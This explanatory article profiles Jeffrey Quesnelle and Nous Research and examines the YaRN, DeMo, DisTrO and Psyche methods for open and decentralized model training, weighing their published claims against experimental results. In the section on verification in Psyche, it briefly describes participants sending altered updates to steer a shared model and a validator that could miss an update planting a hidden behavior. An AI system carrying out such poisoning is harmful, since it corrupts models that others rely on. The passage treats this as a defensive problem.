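# Jeffrey Quesnelle and Nous Research's case for open, decentralized AI training

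## Who is Jeffrey Quesnelle, and what did the YaRN paper contribute?

Jeffrey Quesnelle, known online as emozilla, is a software engineer and a co-founder of Nous Research, a company that builds openly released AI models and the tools to train and run them. He argues that anyone should be able to download a powerful AI model, that the model should follow its user rather than the company that made it, and that people who do not own a large data center should be able to train one. His main reason is political. In an October 2025 podcast interview (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 841 transcript*, 2025), he argued that power accumulates where a few people hold knowledge that others lack. He added that principle alone will not win users, and that open models also have to be the best available.

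So the case depends on engineering as well as argument. Nous first became known for its engineering with YaRN, a 2023 method that lets a language model handle much longer texts than it was trained on.

### Career and the founding of Nous

Quesnelle earned a degree in computer science and mathematics at Oakland University and a master's in computer science at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, where he wrote his thesis on anonymity in the cryptocurrency Zcash. On his personal site, he also lists a 2015 reference book on automotive Ethernet that he co-wrote for Intrepid Control Systems, which makes test tools for vehicle networks. He was Intrepid's director of software development and later principal engineer at Eden Network, a blockchain infrastructure company, according to 茄子 (2026), *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿*, a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch and LinkedIn.

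Nous began in 2022 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, GitHub and Twitter, co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz (2025) in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*. In Quesnelle's account, when ChatGPT was released, the gap between OpenAI's model and any open model felt almost insurmountable. People on the Discord server, some of whom worked at AI companies by day, tried to see how much of ChatGPT they could replicate. The group became a company in 2023, with Quesnelle, Malhotra, Ryan Teknium and Shivani Mitra as co-founders. It later raised venture money but stayed small, with about 30 staff in October 2025, according to Quesnelle.

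He is chief technology officer, the title Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* used for him in January 2025. On October 15, 2025, the host of the TWiT interview introduced him as CEO. He did not correct the host, and TWiT's write-up, *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, also called him CEO. The episode notes for Practical AI's *Hermes Agent* listed him as CTO again on May 21, 2026. If he did formally serve as chief executive, he left the post between October 2025 and May 2026.

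The job went to Dillon Rolnick, though perhaps not at once. He was still chief operating officer on March 4, 2026 (TBPN Digest, *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon*, 2026), but was chief executive by October 7 (Dina, *Nous Research raises $90M to take its Hermes AI agent to businesses*, 2026).

### Some basic terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and the smallest models in the YaRN experiments have about 7 billion of them. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token.

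Training sets the model's parameters. A computer runs the model on a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that followed, and calculates a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one for each parameter, that would have made the right tokens more likely. It applies the corrections and moves on to the next batch. Pre-training, the long first stage, repeats this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and uses most of the computing power. Post-training, a much shorter stage, then uses selected examples and feedback to turn the text predictor into something that answers questions, follows instructions or keeps to a certain character. Engineers call any such extra training on a finished model fine-tuning.

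Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, though its developer may keep the training data and code private. A small group can fine-tune someone else's open-weight model on modest hardware, while pre-training a new one takes far more. Nous made its early Hermes models by fine-tuning, mainly using Meta's Llama models as the base.

The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The original LLaMA models had a window of 2,048 tokens and Llama 2 had 4,096, roughly 3,000 English words, so longer documents did not fit. A Discord group lacked the resources to pre-train a new model with a longer window, so its members looked for a way to extend the window of an existing model.

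### How a model keeps track of position

Language models of this kind relate tokens to one another through attention. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. To calculate how much a token should draw on an earlier one, the model multiplies the token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A high sum means a strong connection. A function called softmax then turns the sums into weights that total one. Many units, called attention heads, do this in parallel.

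That multiplication doesn't depend on the two tokens' positions, so the model needs another way to represent word order. Llama and many other models use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. These group the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treat each pair as a point on a plane, and rotate the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query is at position m and the key is at position n, the query is rotated by m steps and the key by n, so position affects their product only through m − n, the distance between the tokens.

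Each pair turns at its own speed. In a head with 128 dimensions there are 64 pairs, and pair number d, counting from zero, turns by

θ = 10000^(−2d/128) radians per token.

A pair's wavelength, the number of tokens it needs for one full turn, is 2π/θ. The fastest pair turns once about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The pairs work like the hands of a clock, with the fast ones separating neighboring tokens and the slow ones placing a token within the whole text.

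Although this arrangement encodes only distances, the slow pairs make it fail on texts much longer than the training window. Over a window of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair covers about 27 degrees of its circle, so the model is trained on only those angles for that pair. In a text of 60,000 tokens, the same pair goes through the whole circle. Most of those angles are new to the model, and its predictions become unreliable.

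### From dividing positions to YaRN

In 2023, a research team led by Shouyuan Chen and a hobbyist writing as kaiokendev proposed the first remedy, position interpolation, at about the same time. It divides every position by a scale factor s, the ratio of the new window to the old. Extending the window from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens makes s 16, so the last token gets the angles that position 4,096 used to have. Every angle then falls within the range the model saw in training, and a little fine-tuning lets the model adapt.

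Division by 16 makes it harder for the model to tell which of two nearby words came first. In the fastest pair, the difference between adjacent words falls from 57 degrees to less than 4. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) reported in *YaRN* that earlier models fine-tuned this way reached a scale factor of roughly 8 before their output began to degrade.

Bowen Peng, who posted as bloc97 and later became Nous's chief scientist, proposed on Reddit to spread the stretching unevenly across the pairs. His "NTK-aware" method is named after neural tangent kernel theory, which predicts that networks have trouble learning fine detail when their input lacks high frequencies. The method changes the base in the formula above from 10,000 to 10,000 × s^(128/126) and leaves positions unchanged. When s is 16, the new base is about 167,000. The fastest pair keeps its speed, the slowest turns 16 times more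 slowly, and the others slow by amounts in between.

This worked better than position interpolation on models without fine-tuning and worse on models with it, because it didn't slow some of the in-between pairs enough. One pair, with a wavelength of about 4,700 tokens, makes 0.87 of a turn in the original window. It would have to slow down by a factor of 16 to stay within familiar angles, but the new base slows it by a factor of only 7.6. Over 65,536 tokens it therefore makes 1.8 turns and reaches angles that never came up in training. Users had to set s higher than the extension they wanted and find the right value by trial.

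Quesnelle's contribution at this stage was Dynamic NTK, which he also published as a Reddit post. A fixed scale factor suits a growing text poorly. With s set at 16, stretching lowers the model's quality even on short texts, and the model breaks down abruptly beyond the new limit. Quesnelle's variant recomputes the factor at every step, as the larger of 1 and the current length divided by the original window. With an original window of 4,096 tokens, the factor stays at 1 up to that length and reaches 2 at 8,192, and quality declines gradually as the text grows further. Programs usually store the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With Dynamic NTK, they must store the keys before rotation, because each change of s alters the angle of every token in the text.

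YaRN, short for "Yet another RoPE extensioN method", replaces the change of base with an explicit rule for each pair. The rule depends on r, the number of full turns a pair makes within the original window:

- If r is above 32, the pair stays as it is. It has gone round so often that it carries only relative distance, and the model needs it to order nearby words.
- If r is below 1, the pair slows down by the full factor s. It never completed a turn in training, so each angle marked a unique position, and any larger angle would be new.
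- Between these limits the method blends the two treatments, with more slowing for the slower pairs.

Peng and Quesnelle's group found the limits of 1 and 32 by experiment on Llama models and advised tuning them for other models. With a 4,096-token window and 128-dimensional heads, YaRN leaves 21 of the 64 pairs unchanged, slows 18 by the full factor and slows 25 partially. The table gives the factor by which each method slows five of the pairs when the window is extended sixteenfold.

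| Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | "NTK-aware" | YaRN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.3 | 652 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 63 | 65 | 16 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 628 | 6.5 | 16 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 4,712 | 0.87 | 16 | 7.6 | 16 |
| 54,410 | 0.08 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The second part of YaRN is an attention temperature, a number t that divides the attention scores before the softmax. When t is below 1, differences between scores grow, and attention concentrates on fewer tokens. The recommended value is given by √(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1, which for s = 16 multiplies every score by about 1.63. This formula is purely empirical. The group fitted it to the settings that gave the best predictions on four sizes of LLaMA, then found that it also suited Llama 2 fairly well. A programmer can fold the factor into the rotation by lengthening queries and keys by the same amount, so the attention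 code needs no change and the model runs no slower.

### Tests and cost

For the main experiment, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on books cut into 64k-token segments. The sixteenfold extension took 400 training steps and about 1.7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the original pre-training data. They then raised the scale factor s from 16 to 32 and trained for another 200 steps on the same segments. The resulting models worked at 131,072 tokens, which was the longest window in the paper and twice the length of the segments they were fine-tuned on.

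The main measure was perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about each next token; a value of 2 is like guessing between two equally likely options. On ten long mathematical documents, the smaller YaRN model's perplexity fell steadily as it saw more text, from 3.56 with 8,192 tokens of context to 2.37 with 131,072. Code Llama, Meta's programming model with a window of about 100,000 tokens, scored 2.71 at the longest setting. The YaRN models also found a five-digit number hidden in meaningless filler more than 99% of the time, but this test is easy, and the larger Code Llama did equally well on it despite its worse perplexity. Both measures are weak evidence of whether a model can reason over a long document.

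A direct comparison on the older LLaMA 7B, stretched from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, helps show what each part of YaRN contributes. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, perplexity at full length was 3.57 with position interpolation, 8.49 with the "NTK-aware" base and 2.77 with YaRN. YaRN's pair-by-pair rule without the temperature reached 2.81, so the rule accounts for nearly all of the gain on a fine-tuned model. The temperature was decisive without fine-tuning, where full YaRN scored 3.45 and the rule alone scored above 10.

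The paper describes Dynamic NTK as working exceptionally well on models with no fine-tuning, but the same set of tests qualifies that praise. Quesnelle first paired his idea of adjusting the scale as the text grows with the "NTK-aware" method. That combination preserved the original perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens, but perplexity was 5.97 at 4,096 and above 10 at 8,192. The idea worked better when combined with YaRN, where perplexity held at 3.45 all the way to 32,768 tokens.

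The paper's benchmark scores don't fully support its concluding claim of "no downsides". On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with short questions, the 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 55.8 to 51.9 after the extension to 128k, and the smaller one from 43.8 to 41.7. Both scored slightly higher than before on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Training on books may explain part of the loss, as the group suggested.

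The claim that YaRN needs little compute is easier to defend. Training the 128k version of the smaller model took 384 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, or two days on an eight-GPU server. Chen's team had used 640 GPU-hours to reach 16k with position interpolation, and Code Llama's extension took 6,400. Those projects trained on different data for different purposes, so the ratios somewhat overstate YaRN's advantage. In a closer comparison, where both methods doubled Llama 2's context window, YaRN after 400 steps came within 0.01 of the perplexity that position interpolation reached after 1,000.

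### How widely did it spread?

Quesnelle recalled in the TWiT interview that ChatGPT could at first handle only 4,000 tokens, and that the new technique extended the window "by like a factor of 100", to around 100,000. Going from 4,000 to 100,000 is a factor of 25, and the largest extension in the paper is a factor of 32, about a third of what he claimed. That was still a big jump for two days of computing on one server.

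He also said that all the labs took the method up immediately and that "Every model basically nowadays uses it." The two early adopters on record are Code Llama, which raised the rotary base to 1 million, a change Peng and colleagues count as "NTK-aware" scaling, and Alibaba's Qwen 7B, which used Dynamic NTK, Quesnelle's own variant. Both had come out by the time the YaRN paper appeared, so they show how quickly ideas from Peng's and Quesnelle's Reddit posts reached corporate models, but not that those models used YaRN itself. Schwartz reported in 2025 that Meta and DeepSeek had cited Nous's papers on extending model memory, but a company can cite a paper while using a rival method.

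No one outside the large companies could establish that the claim is literally true of "every model", because developers of closed models seldom disclose how they encode position. The claim also blurs the difference between YaRN and related methods. A developer who raises the rotary base, as Meta did for Code Llama, has borrowed the insight that fast and slow pairs need different treatment, but isn't using YaRN's rule or its temperature. The early record supports a claim that YaRN quickly influenced other labs' models, but adoptions from 2023 don't show what share of models from 2025 and 2026 use YaRN itself.

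## How can machines train one model over ordinary internet connections?

Nous built its early Hermes models on Llama, which Meta gave away but could stop offering for free. Peng, Quesnelle and Midha (2024) discussed that risk in *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Quesnelle asked, "What if we don't get Llama 4?" and called that possibility an existential threat, because closed models would keep improving while Nous would be "dead in the water".

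He then asked whether anything stopped Nous from making Llama 4 itself. The obstacle was hardware, since Nous didn't have 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chips at the time. It did have a large community willing to contribute GPUs and electricity, but they were connected only by the internet, which is far too slow for the usual way of training.

### Why training normally needs fast links

The usual way to train one model on many machines is data-parallel training. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from a different share of each batch. The machines then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

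A gradient has one number per parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself, and the machines have to exchange it at every step. Data centers do this over specialized short-range links such as InfiniBand. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that machines on such connections would need about eight days to exchange a single gradient for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The model's training took about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

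### How DeMo shrinks the message

DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization) is an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes. Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024) designed it so that machines still communicate at every step but send much less data. Diederik Kingma, who co-invented the widely used Adam optimizer, worked on DeMo as an independent researcher before joining Anthropic.

Many optimizers keep a momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths out the noise of individual batches. In ordinary data-parallel training, all machines have the same momentum because they average their gradients first. With DeMo, each machine builds up its own momentum from its own gradients. A training step then goes as follows:

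1. The machine shrinks its old momentum m slightly and adds the new gradient g: m ← βm + g. In the main experiments β was 0.999.
2. It cuts the momentum into chunks, such as 64 × 64 blocks, and applies a discrete cosine transform to each. This re-expresses the block's 4,096 numbers as 4,096 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern across the block. JPEG compresses images with the same transform.
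3. It picks the k largest coefficients in each chunk, ignoring plus and minus signs, and sends their values and positions to the other machines.
4. It converts those coefficients back into ordinary numbers, q, and subtracts them from its own momentum: m ← m − q.
5. Every machine combines the messages, averaging any coefficient that several machines sent, and reverses the transform to get a shared update Q. It then changes the parameters x by x ← x − η sign(Q), where η is the learning rate. Every parameter that Q touches moves up or down by the same small amount.

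The subtraction in step 4 lets the machine eventually send the smaller coefficients too. Suppose a chunk has two coefficients that grow by 10 and 3 per training step, and k is 1. Without subtraction, the first is always larger, so the machine never sends the second. With subtraction, the first returns to zero after each message while the second builds up to 3, 6, 9 and 12. On the fourth training step, the second is larger, so the machine sends all four steps' growth at once. Information that doesn't fit into one message arrives later, with only a slight loss from the shrinking in step 1.

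A later revision of the paper, with co-authors from the University of Texas at Austin, includes a test of this step. The group varied the subtracted share of q from none to all on a 300-million-parameter model, and concluded that subtraction plays a critical role. In their test of different values of β, however, they subtracted only a fifth of q.

Another ablation weakens the comparison with JPEG. JPEG works because neighboring pixels tend to be alike, and the 2024 version of the paper conjectured that momentum is similarly smooth. In the revision, the cosine transform clearly beat sending raw momentum values, but a random rotation of the values did about as well as the transform. Smoothness therefore can't be the main reason DeMo works. A likelier reason is that each transmitted coefficient adjusts many parameters a little, while a raw value would adjust only one.

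The 2024 version offered no proof that training would converge and stated that "A large leap of faith was needed." The revision adds a theorem, but it has little bearing on the settings used in practice, because the error bound shrinks as claimed only if the machines send every coefficient or if β approaches zero as training gets longer.

### What the DeMo experiments found

With k = 8, a machine sends 8 of every 4,096 coefficients, or one in 512. Measured traffic for the 300-million-parameter model fell by a factor of only 85, from 636.9 to 7.49 megabytes per step, probably because each coefficient's position must be sent too. At two bytes per number, the full gradient holds about 318 million numbers, and one in 512 of those is about 622,000. The measured traffic is therefore about 12 bytes per coefficient, six times the size of an ordinary gradient value. A 4-byte value and an 8-byte position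 would account for this. Peng and colleagues don't give the byte sizes, so this is an inference, but the traffic of their larger model also works out at about 12 bytes per coefficient.

In the main experiments, they trained models of 300 million and about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using 64 H100s. They compared DeMo with a standard optimizer, AdamW, run with full gradient exchange. Loss in the table is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. HellaSwag is the common-sense test from the YaRN experiments.

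| Model and method | Sent per GPU per step (MB) | Saving | Final loss | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300M, AdamW | 636.9 | 1× | 2.98 | 0.35 |
| 300M, DeMo, k = 8 | 7.49 | 85× | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| 300M, DeMo, k = 1 | 0.93 | 685× | 2.97 | 0.35 |
| 1B, AdamW | 2,416.6 | 1× | 2.73 | 0.43 |
| 1B, DeMo, k = 16 | 55.16 | 44× | 2.63 | 0.47 |
| 1B, DeMo, k = 1 | 3.44 | 703× | 2.76 | 0.41 |

At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with a 44-fold saving was better than the one trained with AdamW. At k = 1, most of that advantage disappeared, and the larger model was slightly worse than its AdamW counterpart.

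The comparison favored DeMo because the AdamW runs used default settings. For the revision, the group tuned AdamW on a 300-million-parameter model with a shorter run, trying eight learning rates and five values of another setting. Tuned AdamW beat DeMo after the same number of updates. The revised paper still includes its original conclusion that DeMo causes "no noticeable slowdown in convergence", but the new experiment supports a weaker claim, that DeMo greatly reduces traffic but gives up some quality per step.

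### The DisTrO report

Nous had announced a larger saving about three months before the DeMo paper, in an August 26, 2024 report on DisTrO (Distributed Training Over-the-Internet). Simon Willison (2024) wrote on his blog the next day that if DisTrO worked as advertised, thousands of home users could contribute GPUs to one project, in the style of SETI@home.

In *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model twice on the same 105 billion tokens with 32 H100s. One run used AdamW with full gradients and the other used a DisTrO version of AdamW. The DisTrO run reached a lower loss, 2.373 against 2.449, but took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1. Each GPU received 86.8 megabytes per step instead of 74.4 gigabytes, an 857-fold reduction.

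That figure depends on an inefficient baseline. The 74.4 gigabytes are exactly 31 times 2.4 gigabytes, the size of the model's gradient at two bytes per parameter, so the count appears to assume that each GPU downloads a complete gradient from each of the 31 others. Clusters commonly use a ring all-reduce instead, in which machines pass partial sums around a circle. Each machine then receives only about twice the gradient's size, however many take part. For this model that is about 4.65 gigabytes, so the reduction in data received would be about 54-fold. The reduction in data sent would be larger for a machine that uploads its message only once.

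In the report's abstract, Nous claimed a reduction of "four to five orders of magnitude" (10,000 to 100,000 times), far above the 857 times it measured. The group expected up to 3,000 times in pre-training with careful settings and reported up to 10,000 times in fine-tuning, but did not publish those experiments. Nous later lowered the general claim to three to four orders of magnitude, according to a copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms.

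The report also left out the algorithm. Nous wrote that it didn't fully understand why DisTrO worked or know whether the saving would grow or shrink with larger models. The project page calls DeMo the "original seed research/idea for DisTrO", so the DeMo paper explains the principle, but it doesn't reproduce the August result. In the DisTrO run, each GPU's message was 2.8 megabytes and the model beat AdamW. The DeMo setting closest in message size, at 3.44 megabytes, fell short of AdamW. At 1 billion parameters, the DeMo setting with the smallest messages that still beat AdamW sent about 350 times less data. Either the unpublished version was better, or differences in data and settings helped it.

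### Sending only signs, and training while waiting

*Democratizing AI* describes two changes that Nous made to the method for Psyche, its training network. One lets machines send only the sign and position of each chosen coefficient, without its size. Nous found that the sizes carried almost no useful information, and dropping them made messages more than three times smaller.

The other change overlaps communication with computation. In the original scheme, a machine waits for everyone's messages before starting the next step. In Psyche, it starts the next step immediately and applies the previous step's results once the new step is done. The drawback is that each machine computes its gradient on parameters that lack the most recent update.

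The DisTrO group estimated that a home connection downloading at 100 megabits per second would need 6.9 seconds to receive the 86.8 megabytes. The run itself took about 2.9 seconds per step, so without overlap a step would take nearly 10 seconds, most of it spent waiting. By a rough calculation, messages a third of the size would take 2.3 seconds to download, which fits within the computing time. This assumes that a server distributes the messages. If each machine had to upload its own message to 31 others at 10 megabits per second, the upload would take over 20 seconds even after compression.

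Nous also expects waiting to matter less as models grow, because it says DisTrO's messages grow more slowly than the model. But in the published DeMo results, the larger model had 3.7 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and its messages were also 3.7 times as large at the same chunk size and k. Heavier compression, with k = 1, also hurt the larger model more. Waiting could still matter less for a different reason, if each machine has more computing to do per step.

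### DiLoCo and tests by other groups

Researchers at Google DeepMind took another approach in 2023 with DiLoCo, in which machines communicate rarely instead of sending small messages at every step. Each machine trains alone for H steps, then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The machines average these differences and use the average, smoothed with a separate momentum term, to update the starting parameters. The researchers found that H could be as high as 500 with only a small loss in quality.

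DiLoCo's messages are still about as large as the model, and the copies of the model diverge while the machines work alone. Training becomes less efficient as machines are added. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch extrapolated that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as centralized training.

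DeMo's developers and outside researchers disagree about whether DeMo or DiLoCo is better. In the revised DeMo paper, DeMo beat DiLoCo with eight machines when both received similar amounts of data. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) found that DiLoCo beat DeMo, also with eight machines, in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. They trained 512-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens and compared both methods with their own, SparseLoCo. The totals in the table are their message sizes multiplied by the number of exchanges.

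| Method | Exchanges | Sent each time (MB) | Sent in total (GB) | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW, full gradients | 2,445 | 1,020 | 2,494 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 163 | 512 | 84 | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of coefficients | 2,445 | 10 | 24 | 2.83 |
| DeMo, 3.12% of coefficients | 2,445 | 40 | 98 | 2.86 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values, H = 15 | 163 | 17 | 2.8 | 2.70 |

DiLoCo reached a lower loss than the heavier DeMo setting while sending less data. Neither group was neutral, since Peng and Quesnelle were testing their own method and Sarfi works at Covenant AI, which runs a competing training network. But both groups found that DeMo trails a well-tuned AdamW, so that result is fairly secure.

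Surprisingly, DeMo did worse when it sent more. Sarfi and colleagues attribute a similar pattern in SparseLoCo to the unsent remainder, which builds up over many steps and smooths updates as momentum does. A machine that sends and subtracts too much empties this remainder. This may also be why Peng's group sometimes subtracted only part of q.

SparseLoCo combines the two approaches. Each machine trains alone for a while, as in DiLoCo, then sends only the largest values from each chunk of its accumulated changes and keeps the rest for later, as in DeMo. Unlike DeMo, it doesn't use a cosine transform. Covenant AI's network used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, in what Sarfi and colleagues describe as the largest run of its kind. SparseLoCo needs two bits per value, because with one bit the loss rose from 2.70 to 4.79. DeMo probably works better with sign-only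 messages because its last step discards the values' sizes anyway.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) describes another combination of DeMo and DiLoCo. This combination matched or beat DiLoCo with less traffic, but only in tests with two and four machines.

*DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Southern Denmark, tested DeMo's method of choosing which values to send, which uses a transform and top-k selection. In a translation task, picking values at random worked better for the same amount of traffic. DeMo's method worked better for image classification and for ordinary language modeling, and language modeling is the case that matters to Nous.

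### What still limits home users

Nous's published comparisons with AdamW stop at 1.2 billion parameters. Nous has since trained much larger models with DisTrO, but measuring any loss in performance would require a second, centralized run on the same data, which is very expensive at that scale. Sarfi and colleagues gave this cost as their reason for not making such a comparison for their 72-billion-parameter model.

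The number of participants is another limit, because each machine needs every other machine's message and downloads grow as more join. In DeMo's 300-million-parameter test with k = 8, a GPU receiving 7.49 megabytes from each of 63 others would download about 470 megabytes per step. A ring all-reduce would need about 1,250 megabytes, so the 85-fold reduction in data sent becomes less than a threefold reduction in data received.

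The revised paper includes a version in which a central server combines the messages and returns one sign per parameter, which comes to about 40 megabytes for this model however many machines take part. Training would then depend on that server. For DeMo in general, Peng and colleagues recommend a small number of data centers, each acting as one large machine and using ordinary data-parallel training internally. Quesnelle described a much broader use on the podcast, with a whole community contributing GPUs.

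Memory is the harder barrier for someone with a single gaming card. DeMo requires each GPU to hold the whole model and its momentum. A variant by From and colleagues splits the model among the GPUs of one server and applies DeMo only between servers. It reached about the same loss as AdamW and ran faster, but each site still needs enough memory for a full copy. Nous chose 40 billion parameters for Consilience, its first model on Psyche, partly so that the model could train on a single Nvidia DGX, a server with eight data-center GPUs.

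Removing that requirement means splitting the model between sites. Pluralis Research does this by having machines hold different layers and pass compressed intermediate results to one another. It has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way, one of them with volunteers' machines. *FoMoE* (2026) pursues the same goal for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token.

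## What has the Psyche network trained, and who can take part?

Psyche, released by Nous Research on May 14, 2025, is a training network that uses DisTrO. DisTrO makes the messages between machines small enough to send over the internet, but a network of machines with different owners also needs a way to divide up the data, cope with machines that drop out and catch participants who cheat.

### How a training round works

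A program on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, keeps the list of participants and tracks the state of the run. The participants' GPU machines, called clients, do the training. They send their updates, which are large, directly to one another instead of through the blockchain.

In its 2025 design post, Nous Research divides a run into epochs of, for example, 500 training steps. An epoch goes as follows:

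1. The coordinator waits until enough clients have connected.
2. New clients download the current model, either from the model-sharing site Hugging Face or in pieces from other clients.
3. The coordinator supplies a random seed, which determines each client's share of the data and which clients act as witnesses.
4. Each client computes its update and shares it while starting on the next step.
5. Witnesses record which updates arrived and send the coordinator a compressed summary. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the epoch ends.
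6. Some clients save a copy of the model, and machines can then leave or join.

If a client crashes during an epoch, the others report it, the coordinator removes it and the remaining clients train on its data. If too many drop out, the epoch ends early. Nous chose this design so that owners of idle GPUs could withdraw them at short notice for a better-paying job. But joining takes some time. A 40-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 80 gigabytes, which takes 11 minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second and nearly two hours at 100 megabits per second.

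### Why cheating is hard to detect

The witnesses' summary is a Bloom filter, a short string of bits that shows whether an item is probably in a set. It can show that a client delivered an update, but not that the client did the training honestly. A participant could send invented numbers to earn a reward, or slightly altered ones to steer the model.

Two honest machines rarely get exactly the same result from the same work, so you can't check one machine's work just by having another repeat it and looking for an exact match. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and training involves billions of such additions. DisTrO adds more variation because it sends only the largest coefficients, and when two are almost tied, a tiny difference between machines can change which one it sends.

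Psyche therefore has to test whether two updates are similar enough. Nous proposed combining several measures, including how far the two sets of chosen coefficients overlap and how much their values differ in total, because an attacker could get around any single measure. Too strict a threshold would reject legitimate updates, while too loose a threshold would let an attacker push the model slightly at every step without leaving the permitted range. Nous had a theoretical model for verification, but wrote that a practical implementation was "still an open problem".

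There is no public evidence that Nous has since solved it. LambdaClass, an engineering firm that helps build Psyche, wrote in an undated post, *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, that the similarity measures were still "being explored". Nous hasn't reported a solution in its later posts about its training runs either. So far, Nous has relied on admitting only approved machines.

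Covenant AI, the competitor that developed SparseLoCo, checks participants' work without comparing machines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model's predictions improve on a small sample of text. If the update helps more on random data than on the data assigned to that participant, the participant gets a negative score for possibly having copied someone else's work. This method rewards useful updates, but an update could improve predictions and still plant a hidden behavior. The method also makes training depend on the validator. Covenant AI reported in *Checkpoint-One* that its validator had sometimes run out of memory, which could put participants out of sync.

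### The 15B demonstration and Consilience

In December 2024, before the network opened, Nous used Psyche's code to train a 15-billion-parameter model in public. The run lasted more than 11,000 steps, kept going when individual machines failed, and sped up when others joined. The GPUs came from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, all suppliers of data-center computing. Nous presented the run as a test of robustness and gave no benchmark scores for the model.

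Consilience, the first run on the network itself, was much more ambitious. Nous planned to pre-train a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens of web text and code. It chose broad data over specialized data that would raise benchmark scores.

The run stopped far short of that. The Psyche Foundation last updated the model's files on August 14, 2025, three months after the launch. Lidin and colleagues put the training at 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan. If the training took the full three months, the network averaged about 150,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the rest would have taken another four years.

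Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever and announced a move "from provability to performance". The company turned to small experiments with different data mixtures, meant to produce a recipe for future models. Quesnelle's account uploaded several of the resulting 4-billion-parameter models.

The table compares Consilience with other models, using scores from Lidin and colleagues. The computation column is an estimate from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

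| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | HellaSwag | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10B | 1T | 0.6 × 10²³ | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Data center | 7B | 2T | 0.8 × 10²³ | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | 84.3 | 65.6 |

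Consilience used more than three times as much computation as the smallest Llama 2 but scored lower on all seven tests in the comparison. On MMLU, which has four options per question, it did no better than guessing.

Some of the shortfall has little to do with the network. Covenant-72B finished with a short phase of training on higher-quality data, including instructions and mathematics, which tends to help on harder tests. Nous had planned such a phase for a second version of Consilience, but the run ended long before that. Consilience's data also included a large multilingual collection, while the tests are in English. Without a centrally trained model on the same data, no one can tell how much of the shortfall, if any, came from DisTrO. The run showed that Psyche could keep a 40-billion-parameter model training for months, but it didn't produce a competitive model.

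### Hermes 4.3 and its centrally trained twin

For Hermes 4.3, Nous went back to improving another company's model, doing only the post-training itself. It started from Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter open-weight model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, 24 Psyche nodes in data centers processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second. The nodes exchanged all their updates while computing, so training was as fast as it would have been in one place.

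Nous also trained a second version centrally and found that the Psyche version did better on benchmarks. It took this as confirmation that the network was ready for production work. But the central run also used a different optimizer, AdamW instead of DisTrO, and split the model's stored parameters among GPUs, whereas the Psyche run split the calculations within each layer. If DisTrO's update rule suited this job better, it would have produced better results in a single data center too. Nous also reported only one run of each kind, so chance could explain a small difference.

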